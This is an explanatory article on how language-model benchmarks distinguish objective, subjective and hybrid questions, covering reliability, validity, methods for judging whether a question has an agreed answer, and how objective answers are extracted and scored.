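# Objective, Subjective and Hybrid Questions in the Evaluation of Language Models

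## What do "objective", "subjective" and "hybrid" mean in testing a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what users type. Companies, academic researchers and government institutes test these models by asking them sets of questions and scoring the replies. A set of questions with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. Some questions have one answer that nobody who knows the subject would dispute. Others ask what ought to be done, or what the model itself thinks, and have no list of right answers. Many evaluations mix the two. These cases can conveniently be called "objective", "subjective" and "hybrid", but this three-way division isn't standard, and authors use all three words differently. Two papers can call their scores "objective" for quite different reasons, so anyone who reports such a score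 should say which paper's definition it follows.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Its allocation rule gives 1 point for each year of waiting and 4 points for the best tissue match. Patient A has waited 6 years and is not the best match, so A gets 6 points. Patient B has waited 3 years and is the best match, so B gets 7. A tester gives a model these facts and asks which patient ranks first under the rule.

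That is the question, or "item", as test-makers call it. The model's reply is the response. The tester has stored the correct answer, "B", in an answer key, and a grader compares the response with the key and assigns a score, here 1 or 0. The grader may be a few lines of code, a person or another language model, which testers call an LLM (large language model) judge. When a one-word key isn't enough to grade a response, the grader uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry different weights. Most of these terms are older than language models. Guidelines for written-answer tests from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States already use the terms task, response, rubric and scorer, although the scorers there are people.

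A model rarely answers a multiple-choice question with just a letter. It usually writes a paragraph, so software has to extract the answer before comparing it with the correct one. School examinations hardly need this extraction step. *OpenCompass* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory about its open-source testing platform, therefore splits the last stage of an evaluation into cleaning up the output, extracting the answer and scoring it.

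### Objective, normative, attitude, hybrid

An objective question has one answer, or one closed set of answers, that informed people do not dispute. "Who ranks first under the rule?" is objective because anyone who adds 3 and 4 will conclude that B does, even someone who thinks the rule is cruel.

If the question is just "Who should get the kidney?", without the words "under the rule", people no longer agree on the answer. Some would follow the points. Others would choose A, who has waited twice as long, and their choice would not be a calculation error. Such a question is subjective, meaning that it has no undisputed answer because it asks what should be done or what the model thinks. This one is a normative question because it asks what should be done. "Do you think waiting should count for more?" is an attitude question because it asks for the model's own view or preference.

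Normative and attitude questions often share a topic, as they do here, and are easy to confuse, but they call for different evidence. A reply to "Who should get the kidney?" is a claim about two patients, and a grader can assess the reasons for it. A reply to "Do you think waiting should count for more?" is data about the model, so a tester has to ask whether the model would give the same reply tomorrow or under a different wording, and whether the reply reflects anything stable.

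Neither the subject of a question nor the length of its answer determines its type. People disagree about how much weight waiting should get, but "At what rate does A draw level with B?" has an undisputed answer. If each year of waiting earned 1⅓ points instead of 1, both patients would have 8 points, and at any higher rate A would come first. A request to set out the whole calculation in full sentences is still an objective question, however long the reply.

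A hybrid set-up combines checks against a fixed standard with judgement. Suppose the tester asks for a recommendation with reasons and marks it out of 10, with 4 points for correct totals and ranking and 6 for the quality of the reasoning. A model could earn full marks by reporting totals of 6 and 7, noting that the rule favours B, and then arguing carefully for departing from the rule. It would lose marks if it added up the points wrongly, even if it recommended B. This example combines the two kinds of marking within one question. They can also be combined in the grading procedure, where code checks the sums and a person reads the reasons, or across a whole test that contains both ranking questions and questions about who deserves the organ.

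### Reliability and validity

What a score is worth depends on two properties that psychologists and test-makers have studied for a century. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. In ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* the entry covers consistency from one version of a test to another and also consistency between scorers, known as inter-rater reliability. Language models bring a further source of variation, because the same model may answer the same question differently on two runs. Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind many reliability calculations, writes an observed score as a sum:

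X = T + E

X is the score a test taker gets on one occasion. T is the "true score", the average the test taker would get over a very large set of possible conditions, such as every version of the test or every scorer who might mark it. E is the error of measurement, the part of X that does not carry over to another occasion. Scores are more reliable when the errors are smaller relative to the real differences between test takers.

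Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. ETS defines validity relative to a purpose, so the same scores can be highly valid for one use and much less valid for another, and no single statistic can establish how valid they are. Suppose a model answers "B" to the ranking question in all of a hundred runs. This perfectly consistent result is some evidence that the model can apply a simple points rule, though a single item is limited evidence. It is almost no evidence of good judgement in medical ethics. Consistency also doesn't protect against a faulty key. If the tester had typed "A" into the key by mistake, the code would have marked the model wrong all hundred times.

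Abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or moral judgement, are harder to test. Psychologists call these abilities constructs, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for this, including whether the test looks like a fair representation of the construct (face validity), whether its tasks cover all the important aspects (content validity), and whether its results correlate with those of tests of similar things but not with those of tests of different things. Content validity matters most for the choice between objective and subjective questions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the concern that an evaluation may cover only the part of its construct that is easy to measure. For example, a benchmark for "fair allocation of organs" that contained only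 arithmetic problems would lack content validity, even if its scores were reliable.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the concept they tested or no definition, and that a little under half reported no argument or evidence for their construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that fixing common faults, such as test questions leaking into training data or human labelling errors, would make benchmarks more reliable, but that reliability is not the final goal. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only just emerging.

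Engineers and psychologists use "reliability" differently. A comment on the NIST draft from Princeton University quotes NIST's risk framework, where reliability means that an item performs as required, without failure, over a given time. A test that is highly reliable in the psychologists' sense could show that a model is unreliable in the engineers' sense, because the model often fails at its task.

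### The words come from school examinations

The contrast between objective and subjective tests goes back at least to the 1920s, when American educators were promoting short-answer exams as a replacement for essays. Paterson (1925), in *Preparation and Use of New-Type Examinations*, a manual for teachers, called a measuring instrument objective when two or more competent examiners who use it get precisely the same result. He gave the example of the clinical thermometer, which had replaced the doctor's hand on the patient's forehead. Essays were "subjectively evaluated" because a teacher's standard changed from paper to paper, and neat handwriting or a lecturer's pet phrases could sway the mark. Paterson used both words to describe the marking, and didn't suggest that the content of an essay was a matter of opinion. One of his examples of an old-style question was "Describe the secretion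 of gastric juice", to which a complete textbook answer ran to 43 points under 12 headings.

Supporters of the reform knew it had drawbacks. A new-type paper replaced ten or twelve long questions with something like 80 to 100 short ones, and the examiner inferred a grasp of the whole process from correct answers to a few key questions about it. Paterson claimed that the new papers covered the subject better, but conceded that the essay was perhaps at least as good a test of thinking. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual on tests for job applicants, noted that the more a test constrains the response, the more objective the scoring becomes and the less reliable each separate item. A true-false item on the distance from New York to Chicago is easy to mark, but someone who has no idea gets it right half the time, so the natural remedy was to use many items.

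The meanings of the two words have since changed. ETS still uses them to describe scoring. Objective scoring requires no judgement and gives the same result whoever does it, while subjective scoring requires judgement, so two scorers may differ over the same response. In classrooms, the words came to describe the form of the answer instead. *Objective or Subjective?*, a teacher's 2015 blog post from Palomar College, quotes a training handout that classes a question as objective if students pick an option or supply a word or short phrase, and as "subjective or essay" if they organise an original answer. The handout includes problem solving among its examples of subjective questions.

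### From examination papers to benchmarks

Chinese researchers brought the classroom sense into the testing of language models with GAOKAO-Bench, which is built from China's national college entrance exam. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts 2,811 questions from the 2010 to 2022 exams by whether they needed human scoring. The 1,781 objective questions were various kinds of multiple-choice items, and code compared the model's choice with the standard answer. Two teachers marked each reply to the 1,030 subjective questions for its reasoning as well as its result, and the researchers averaged the two marks.

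Each of those subjective questions still had a standard answer. The category includes 167 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions and 28 that ask for famous passages from memory. These make up nearly a fifth of the category, and informed people do not dispute their answers. Even a geography question that sounds normative, asking for measures to protect ancient rice terraces from the effects of tourism, has fixed marking criteria. They list acceptable measures, such as a cap on visitor numbers, and any three earn the full 10 points.

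The better of two GPT-4 versions scored 72.2% on the objective questions and 51.9% on the subjective ones. "Subjective" here describes questions that require a written answer, not matters of opinion, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-4 was weaker on contested issues. The same model fell from 53.7% to 24.1% in the mathematics paper for science students, where the answers are not in dispute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the written mathematics questions require the right formulas and longer chains of steps. Guessing probably plays a part too, since the written questions have no options to choose from. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, and LLaMA-7b, a small early model, scored 21.1% on the objective part.

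Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo grade the subjective answers using criteria written by teachers. Its total scores differed from the teachers' by up to about 2% of the maximum score in the sciences and around 5% in the humanities. They attributed the closer agreement in the sciences to more explicit answers and criteria. If so, subjective questions vary widely in how much judgement they require from the grader.

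By 2026 the definitions had changed. *OpenCompass* calls an evaluation objective if there is a definitive "gold standard" answer that software can compare with the output. Its examples are multiple-choice questions, mathematical questions and code generation, and its measures include accuracy (the share of correct answers) and exact match. Subjective evaluation covers open-ended tasks without a unique gold answer, such as creative writing, logical debate and replies to complex instructions. An LLM judge typically rates the output for qualities such as coherence and usefulness. A fill-in-the-blank mathematics question that GAOKAO-Bench classed as "subjective" would be objective under the OpenCompass definition.

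This is closer to the idea of an undisputed answer, but not the same. Code generation counts as objective even though many different programs can solve the same problem, because they all have to meet the same standard. A request for a short story counts as subjective even though it calls for neither a recommendation nor the model's opinion. Its quality is hard to judge because readers may agree that one story is better than another without being able to say what a perfect one would look like. The OpenCompass team uses "hybrid" to mean a grader that combines a rule in code with an LLM judge, on tasks that have correct answers. The kidney recommendation, which is given marks for reasoning, is hybrid in a wider sense.

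### Three properties behind one word

"Objective" can mean that informed people agree on the answer to a test item, that the response format is closed (the model has to pick from a list or fill a narrow slot), or that scoring is mechanical. All three are true of a multiple-choice arithmetic test, which is presumably why one word has long been used for them all. Variations on the kidney case, and one proof, show that they can occur separately.

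| Question | Agreed answer? | Closed format? | Mechanical scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ranks first under the rule, A or B? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how the rule ranks the two patients. | Yes | No | Only in part: code can look for the totals, but a reader has to follow the explanation |
| Prove this trigonometric identity. | Yes: a proof is valid or it is not | No | No: a competent reader has to check the steps |
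| Who should get the kidney, A or B? | No | Yes | Yes: code can count the choices |
| Who should get the kidney, and why? | No | No | No |

The proof example comes from the teacher who wrote the Palomar College post. In reply to a reader, she called "Prove this identity" a subjective question because students take different routes and she has to read each proof and accept any valid one. She said the question would become more objective if students were told to use the difference of squares. This describes her marking accurately, but the extra instruction only reduces the number of routes open to the student. Two competent mathematicians who disagree about a trigonometric proof will expect that one of them has made a mistake, and they will look for it. If the student wrote the same proof in a formal language, a program could score it mechanically by the same standard of correctness. The proof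 is therefore objective under the definition based on undisputed answers, although it takes more work to grade. Establishing that an answer is undisputed is a separate and often difficult problem.

Shimorina and Belz (2021) make a similar separation in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a form on which researchers record how people judged a language system's output. Researchers state what quality an evaluation assesses and, separately, whether each assessment is objective or subjective. Shimorina and Belz call an assessment objective if repeating it on the same output always gives the same result; ratings, opinions and preferences are subjective. They note that a chatbot's friendliness would normally be assessed with ratings, but that one could also count certain words in its replies. The count would be perfectly repeatable, but it might not be a valid measure of friendliness, and people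 could still disagree about how friendly the chatbot was.

Closed questions about moral disputes are the opposite of the proof, and are easier to misread. "Who should get the kidney, A or B?" is a forced choice, meaning the model must pick one of the listed options. Code can record the pick without any judgement. A count of how often the model chooses each patient describes only the model's choices. But if the tester stores "B" as the correct answer, the same code will produce an accuracy score that looks just like the score for the ranking question, even though it measures how often the model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

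## How can one tell whether a question has a single uncontroversial answer?

A question has an agreed answer only if its wording settles what is being asked, including any date, place or convention that affects the answer. An answer must also exist, someone must know it, and informed people must accept it. "Which patient ranks first under the rule?" meets these conditions because the tester supplies the rule and the facts, and anyone can check the calculation. When a question falls short, the remedy depends on which condition it fails. Adding detail can fix a vague question but not an unsolved one, which needs research.

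### Six hard cases

| Question | Obstacle to an agreed answer | Version that has one |
|---|---|---|
| How many continents are there? | Countries teach different conventions | How many are there if the Americas count as one, and Europe and Asia as two? |
| How many civilians died in this war? | Investigators dispute incomplete evidence | How many civilian deaths had the UN mission confirmed by 31 December? |
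| What is the best treatment for this patient? (no description given) | Missing context | Which treatment does this guideline list first for a patient with these test results? |
| Is Fermat's last theorem true? (asked in 1990) | An answer existed, but nobody had a proof | The same question, asked today |
| Name a prime number below 10. | None, although four answers are right | No change needed: the key lists 2, 3, 5 and 7 |
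| Is it wrong to torture a child for fun? | None in practice, although philosophers dispute what makes the answer true | No change needed |

The answer to "How many continents are there?" depends on a convention, although the question looks purely geographical. Schools in most English-speaking countries teach seven, while schools in much of Latin America count the Americas as one and teach six. Pupils from both systems can agree about every coastline on the map, so they can settle the disagreement by saying which convention they are using.

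An argument about war deaths is harder to settle. Even if everyone agrees on the dates, the borders and whether to include people who died of hunger, two careful investigators may give different weight to hospital records and household surveys. There is a true number, but neither can prove what it is. The reworded question in the table has an agreed answer because it is about a published report. But it tests something different, since a model that has memorised the report can answer it without being able to weigh evidence. A tester who cares about weighing evidence should keep the original question and accept that no single figure can be treated as correct.

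The question about the undescribed patient leaves out facts, such as blood pressure, and priorities, such as whether the patient cares more about living as long as possible or having the fewest side effects. Once the question states both, it may well have an agreed answer. Which priorities the patient ought to have is a separate, normative question. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, "Is coffee good for you?", where a reply praising antioxidants would be wrong for people with certain health conditions.

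Fermat's last theorem shows that a question can become objective without any change in its wording. In 1990 the answer was already logically determined, but a tester would have had nothing to put in the answer key until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Other questions, such as "Who is the prime minister?", have answers that change over time, so an answer key needs a date.

The moral question is the most awkward case. Some philosophers think moral claims state facts and others think they express attitudes, but both camps would say that torturing a child for fun is wrong. Since informed people do not dispute the answer, the question counts as objective under the definition used here, and a tester can score it against a key. However, the score has limited use, because a model that gives the same judgement as nearly everyone else may still give any of several answers to the kidney question,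 on which people who know all the facts disagree. If someone did dispute the answer about torture, the tester would have no proof or measurement to show them, only everyone else's agreement.

### Disagreement has several causes

If people give different answers to a question, it may be subjective, but it may also be vague or hard. For example, people can disagree about the following puzzle even though its answer is not a matter of opinion. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but the right answer is 5p, because the bat then costs £1.05.

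Missing context also causes disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues asked people to compare replies from pairs of models, first with only the user's question as context. They then gave both the models and the evaluators invented background, written as follow-up questions and answers ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."). The evaluators agreed with one another more often for all three pairs of models, but the increase was statistically significant for only one, where agreement rose from 66% to 75%. At least some of the original disagreement for that pair probably came from people imagining different users.

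*Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin and Zhu, 2018) tries to separate two of these causes statistically. In crowdsourcing, a client pays many people online to answer small questions, such as whether a picture contains a fashion item, and then combines their answers. The usual methods assume that each question has one right answer and treat workers who often disagree with the others as unreliable, which is unfair to competent workers with unusual taste.

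In Jin and Zhu's model, an answer comes about in two steps. The worker first forms a view of what the right answer is. That view depends on the worker's preferences and on features of the question, so two workers can reach different views without either making a mistake. Difficulty then gets in the way. The probability that a worker gives the answer that matches their own view is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(expertise − difficulty)))

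where exp is the exponential function. If expertise equals difficulty, p is 0.5. It rises to about 0.88 when expertise is 2 units higher and falls to about 0.12 when it is 2 units lower. On a yes-or-no question 0.12 is worse than tossing a coin, which allows the model to represent trick questions like the one about the bat and ball.

In the model so far, any split among the workers could come from different preferences or from mistakes. To separate the two, Jin and Zhu assume that there are only a few kinds of preference and that each worker leans towards some of them. Preferences then create a pattern across questions. For example, people who choose the blue shirt will also tend to choose the blue hat, while mistakes are more scattered.

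The model measures subjectivity by the expected number of different answers that the groups of workers regard as correct. Suppose one group would call a photograph beautiful 90% of the time and another group 20% of the time. Their answers differ with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the expected number of answers is 1.74. If both groups said "beautiful" 90% of the time, it would be 1.18. But if both said it 50% of the time, it would be 1.5 even though the groups are equally likely to call the photograph beautiful, so the measure also increases with indecision within a group.

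Jin and Zhu tested the model on ten sets of crowdsourced answers by hiding some answers and predicting them. A model with one shared preference predicted best on all four sets of factual questions. For dog breeds, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a model with two preferences. The other six sets involved more judgement. Jin and Zhu split one of these into five smaller tasks, and two preferences beat one on all ten resulting tasks, but by only 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. Five postgraduate students also ranked 60 of the pictures by difficulty and by subjectivity. Their rankings largely matched the model's estimates, though the students' impressions could themselves be wrong.

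Three of the ten tasks asked workers to spot sky, buildings or computers in pictures. These sound like factual questions, yet two preferences fit them better, perhaps because workers understood the questions differently. One picture showed an extraterrestrial sky, which the model rated as hard but not very subjective. Jin and Zhu suggest that novices failed to recognise it, but the problem may also be that the question didn't specify what counts as sky. More fundamentally, the model cannot distinguish people who share a mistake from people who share a taste, because both groups consistently agree among themselves.

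### What agreement can establish

Anthropologists have long faced a similar problem. A researcher who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may want to know what the community believes, and there is no answer key for that. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder showed how to estimate both the community's answers and each person's knowledge of them using only the agreement among people's answers, a method known as cultural consensus theory.

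The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed probability of knowing any given answer. This probability is the person's competence, D. People who don't know an answer guess evenly among the L options. Two people therefore agree whenever both know the answer, and otherwise they agree by luck one time in L. The share of questions on which they match should be

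M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Suppose three people take a long true-false test. The first and second match on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. With L = 2, the formula gives D₁D₂ = 0.48, D₁D₃ = 0.40 and D₂D₃ = 0.30. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so the first person's competence is 0.8. The other two have competences of 0.6 and 0.5. The researcher can now infer the answer key from a vote weighted by competence, without having seen any correct answers.

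All of this assumes a single key, and the theory includes a test of that assumption. The researcher puts the products for every pair of people into a square table. If everyone draws on the same key, a single list of competences should reproduce nearly the whole table. Each eigenvalue of the table measures how much of its pattern one such list accounts for. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest eigenvalue should be at least three times the second largest, and no one should have a clearly negative competence. In data from Guatemala that Romney and his co-authors analysed, women's answers about which diseases are contagious fitted a single key, but their answers about which need "hot" or "cold" remedies did not.

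The test applies to a whole set of questions, so a set can pass despite disputes over a few of them. Suppose two equally large camps answer a true-false test without guessing, each following its own key. If the keys agree on a share m of the questions, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is roughly m / (1 − m). The ratio reaches the threshold of 3 when the keys agree on three quarters of the questions, and 9 when they agree on 90%. A 100-question test could therefore pass easily even if ten questions split the respondents in half. Anyone using the method to find uncontroversial questions should also check the split on each one.

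A shared answer may also be false. "Competence" here means knowing what the group believes. If most respondents gave the intuitive wrong answer to a whole series of puzzles like the bat and ball, the method would treat 10p as the agreed answer and assign low competence to the few who said 5p. Agreement is also weak evidence when people have copied from the same source, because their answers are not independent. The same concern applies to language models trained on much the same text.

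### Sorting questions that already exist

Few benchmark builders use such statistics. Many instead ask a language model to sort the questions and then have people check some of the results, though what these people check varies a good deal.

For *FanOutQA*, Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) wanted questions with a single factual answer that a model could find only by combining several Wikipedia articles. Students wrote 1,418 of them. As one step in a longer clean-up, GPT-4 judged whether each question was "deterministic", with one unambiguously correct answer, and "objective", with an answer based on facts rather than feelings or opinions. The researchers instructed it to judge each question as of January 2024, reason step by step and finish with Y or N. They then reviewed by hand every question that got an N. After the full clean-up, 1,034 questions remained.

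The paper's two examples of questions that are "not objective" lack a single uncontroversial answer for different reasons. "Who are the five most famous celebrities?" depends on how fame is measured, and there is no agreed measure. "What are five inventions in the Industrial Revolution?" has many correct answers, and a historian could check any list of five. Excluding the second question makes scoring easier, even though it isn't a matter of opinion.

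People reviewed only the questions that GPT-4 had flagged at this step, so they could restore a good question but would not catch a bad one that it had passed. Zhu and colleagues report no agreement rate between GPT-4 and the reviewers. One sample question in the finished set asks for the five "most popular" grape varieties in Bordeaux, without specifying whether popularity means area planted or drinkers' preferences.

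FanOutQA's filter gives a yes or a no. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a four-level scale to find conversations in which Claude's values might show. A smaller Claude model rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required of the assistant. It was instructed to check first whether definitive standards could verify the reply. If they could, the conversation belonged at level 1 or 2, and otherwise at level 3 or 4.

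| Level | Label | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purely objective | "Is this SQL query syntactically correct?" |
| 2 | Mostly objective | "Explain how photosynthesis works" |
| 3 | Mostly subjective | "Design a workout routine for my goals" |
| 4 | Purely subjective | "Should I become a vegetarian?" |

Of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 44% were rated level 3 or 4 on a scale that measures how much room the assistant has for judgement. This suited the researchers' purpose, but the scale groups missing context and matters of style with disputes about values, so 44% is not the share of conversations that concern contested questions. One example for level 4 is "What programming language should I learn first?", although a teacher who knew the learner's plans might have an uncontroversial answer. In another example, the filter classed a request for shorter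 product titles for artificial food as subjective.

Six people reviewed the model's decisions on 90 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. According to the appendix, the model put 97.8% of them on the right side of the line between levels 2 and 3 and gave 94.4% exactly the right level. The main text, however, gives 94% for the dividing line. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test how often two reviewers agreed. Without that figure, one can't tell whether the conversations were easy to classify or the reviewers were lenient in judging the model's decisions.

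Malaviya and colleagues allowed a question to have several labels instead of placing it on a single scale. They used GPT-4o to label 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models.

| Label | Share of queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 76% | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" |
| Closed-ended | 27% | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Subjective | 19% | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" |
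| Incomplete | 18% | "What is the best team in the league?" |
| Ambiguous | 2% | "What is a transformer?" |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the labels overlap. The question about the best team counts as incomplete because it doesn't name the league, and as subjective because people disagree about what makes a team the best. The labelling instructions also call it closed-ended because it asks for a short answer. Separate labels have an advantage over a single scale from objective to subjective, and they help prevent misreading of the 76%. For example, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" is open-ended because a good answer can be long or short, simple or technical, but biologists don't dispute the basic mechanism.

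There are reasons for some caution about these percentages. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies, supplied 2,500 of the queries, so the figures mainly describe what its users type. At least 3.6% of the queries must have been labelled both open-ended and closed-ended, although GPT-4o's instructions define open-ended queries as lacking a single, concise answer and closed-ended queries as requiring a concise one. Malaviya and colleagues recruited people to validate their work, but those people checked the invented background information, not these labels.

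### Writing questions of a known type

Another approach is to write the questions so that their type is known from the start. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) started with questions that have a list of correct answers and used GPT-5 to rewrite each one in three ways. The single-answer version adds a clue that only one item on the list fits. The multi-answer version accepts any item, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The ambiguous version removes a necessary detail from the single-answer version. For example, a question about a language spoken in the Jammu region of India was changed to refer only to "that region".

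Graduate students checked all the versions and searched the web to verify the single answers. Of 592 single-answer questions, they accepted 497 unchanged, edited 67 and rejected 28. The multi-answer questions needed less work, with 48 edits and one rejection. The ambiguous questions needed the most work, with 218 edits and 26 rejections, because GPT-5 often removed too much, leaving only "Who said that?", or too little, leaving the question answerable. The finished set has 539 questions of each type.

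GPT-5 graded the replies, with separate instructions for each type of question. On a single-answer question, a reply is correct if it gives the right answer and no conflicting one. On a multi-answer question, everything the reply names must be on the list of correct answers, but it needn't name them all. On an ambiguous question, the model must ask for clarification, point out the problem or decline to answer. If it asks for clarification but also commits to an answer, it fails. One person also graded 50 replies per model for each type, and GPT-5 agreed with that person in 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of cases. Such high agreement is plausible because the grader has little left to decide once someone has settled the question's type.

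The instructions greatly affect the score. GPT-4.1 got 94.8% on the single-answer questions, 91.8% on the multi-answer ones and 0% on the ambiguous ones. None of the other four models asked for clarification more than 3.5% of the time. These low rates may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer". A model that followed this strictly could hardly have asked for clarification. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply.

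Goloburda and colleagues' results suggest that a tester can't replace this labelling by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether its answers vary. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows all of them, each may come up only one time in N, so a well-informed model looks unsure. As with disagreement among people, the variation alone doesn't show its cause. On ambiguous questions, however, the models tended to settle on one reading and repeat it, and these replies scored as more certain on standard measures of uncertainty than wrong answers to ordinary questions.

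### Whose agreement counts?

All these methods rely on somebody's idea of who is informed, so one can object that "uncontroversial" only means "uncontroversial among the people we asked". Classrooms in Ohio and Bogotá each have an agreed answer to the continents question, but the answers differ. Huang and colleagues print a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The user considers the matter settled, but ChatGPT's reply is about a wider group, Islamic scholars, who disagree among themselves. Even Jin and Zhu have to choose whose answer to report. When their model finds several groups of workers with different answers, it can report the answer of the largest group or of the most expert one. They chose the largest, reasoning that most of their tasks were simple and the stored answers probably reflected mainstream opinion.

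Agreement is always agreement among some group, as the objection says, but this doesn't make the label "uncontroversial" arbitrary. An evaluator can name the group and report how much of it agreed, so that others can check the claim. For example, an evaluator might report that 38 of 40 kidney specialists (95%) from six countries, answering separately, chose the same option. If the 40 were a random sample, the figure for all such specialists could plausibly be anywhere between about 83% and 99%. Readers can also object that the panel included no patients, which matters a great deal for "Who should get the kidney?" but hardly at all for "Which patient ranks first under the rule?".

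The evaluator still has to decide how much agreement is enough, and has to choose the panel without looking at its answers. If the evaluator removes specialists who gave the unpopular answer, on the grounds that they can't be properly informed, the remaining panel will agree on any question.

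## How are objective questions scored, and where does the scoring fail?

To score an objective question, a tester gets a reply from the model, extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the average mark over all the questions. Any of these steps can go wrong, even when the question needs only simple arithmetic. In the kidney example, A and B tie when each year of waiting earns 1⅓ points, but a scoring program can mark a reply that gives this rate as wrong.

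### From a reply to a score

The tester first decides on the instructions, the tools the model may use and how long it may work. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code and use up to 1,000,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If it reaches the limit without submitting an answer, it gets 0 points. The score therefore describes the model under these conditions, and a larger limit might raise it.

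The next step is to extract the answer from the model's reply. If the model replies, "They draw level at 4/3 points a year, compared with the current rate of 1," a program that takes the last number will extract 1 and mark the reply wrong. Testers try to prevent this by asking for the answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end. FrontierMath requires a short Python function that returns the answer, so the program never has to search through prose. But a model can solve the problem and still lose the point by submitting a function that doesn't run.

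The program then has to recognise 4/3, 1⅓ and "one and a third" as the same number. This step, called normalisation, also requires the tester to decide how much rounding to accept. At a rate of 1.3, B would still be ahead by a tenth of a point, so a strict tester would reject 1.3. At 1.33, B would be ahead by a hundredth of a point, but most people would accept 1.33 as the right answer, rounded. The tester should report the tolerance they choose.

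### Comparing the answer with the key

| Method | What the grader does | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Option matching | Code compares the chosen letter with the key | Gives credit for guessing and elimination |
| Exact match | Code compares the two strings of characters | Rejects "four thirds" if the key is "4/3" |
| Symbolic checking | Software works out whether two mathematical expressions are equal | Fails on expressions it can't read |
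| Running tests | Software runs the model's program and checks what it does | Tests are too strict or too lenient |
| LLM judge with a key | A language model decides whether the answer means the same as the key | Misjudges vague or unusual answers |

The name of a scoring method does not always describe what the grader does. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, call about three quarters of the questions "exact-match", which refers to the kind of answer the questions ask for. But they used OpenAI's o3-mini model as a judge to compare the answers with the key, so that a decimal could match a fraction.

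For programming tasks, a set of tests replaces the answer key. The benchmark SWE-bench uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. The model is given the report and the existing code, and has to write a change. Software then runs hidden tests on the change, which must pass all of them. Some of these tests failed before the project's developers fixed the problem, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In principle, a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like the developers' own.

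This kind of direct checking also works for some questions outside programming. If a tester asks for any prime number between 1,000 and 2,000, an answer key that lists only one prime would mark nearly every correct reply wrong, but a few lines of code can check whether a number is prime. Testers can also combine methods, for example by using an LLM judge only when a rule in code finds no match.

### Multiple choice against free answers

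Multiple choice is easy to grade, but it changes the task. Someone who can't work out the draw-level rate may still recognise 1⅓ among four options, or rule out the other three. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% would then imply that it knew 60% of the answers. Models can do better than blind guessing, so the true share may be lower.

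Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects with ten options per question, where chance would give 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it got 83%. The options alone therefore contain clues to the answer, but these results don't show that a model uses them when it can also read the question. A model without this training got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

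Chandak and colleagues then compared several scoring methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the hardest problems without options, and a rule-based program checked its answers. This served as the standard for the other methods. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

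If two graders each pass half the answers, chance agreement is 50%. Agreement on 86% of the answers then gives a π of 0.72.

| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3, a large model, compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |
| A small Qwen3 model compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the free answer without a key | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
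| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the multiple-choice mismatches, the model chose the correct option although its free answer was wrong, so the low figure doesn't mean that the code misread the chosen letters. An average can also mislead. The model's accuracy was about 50% on the true-or-false version, close to the 52% from comparing its free answers with the key, but the two methods often gave different results for the same question.

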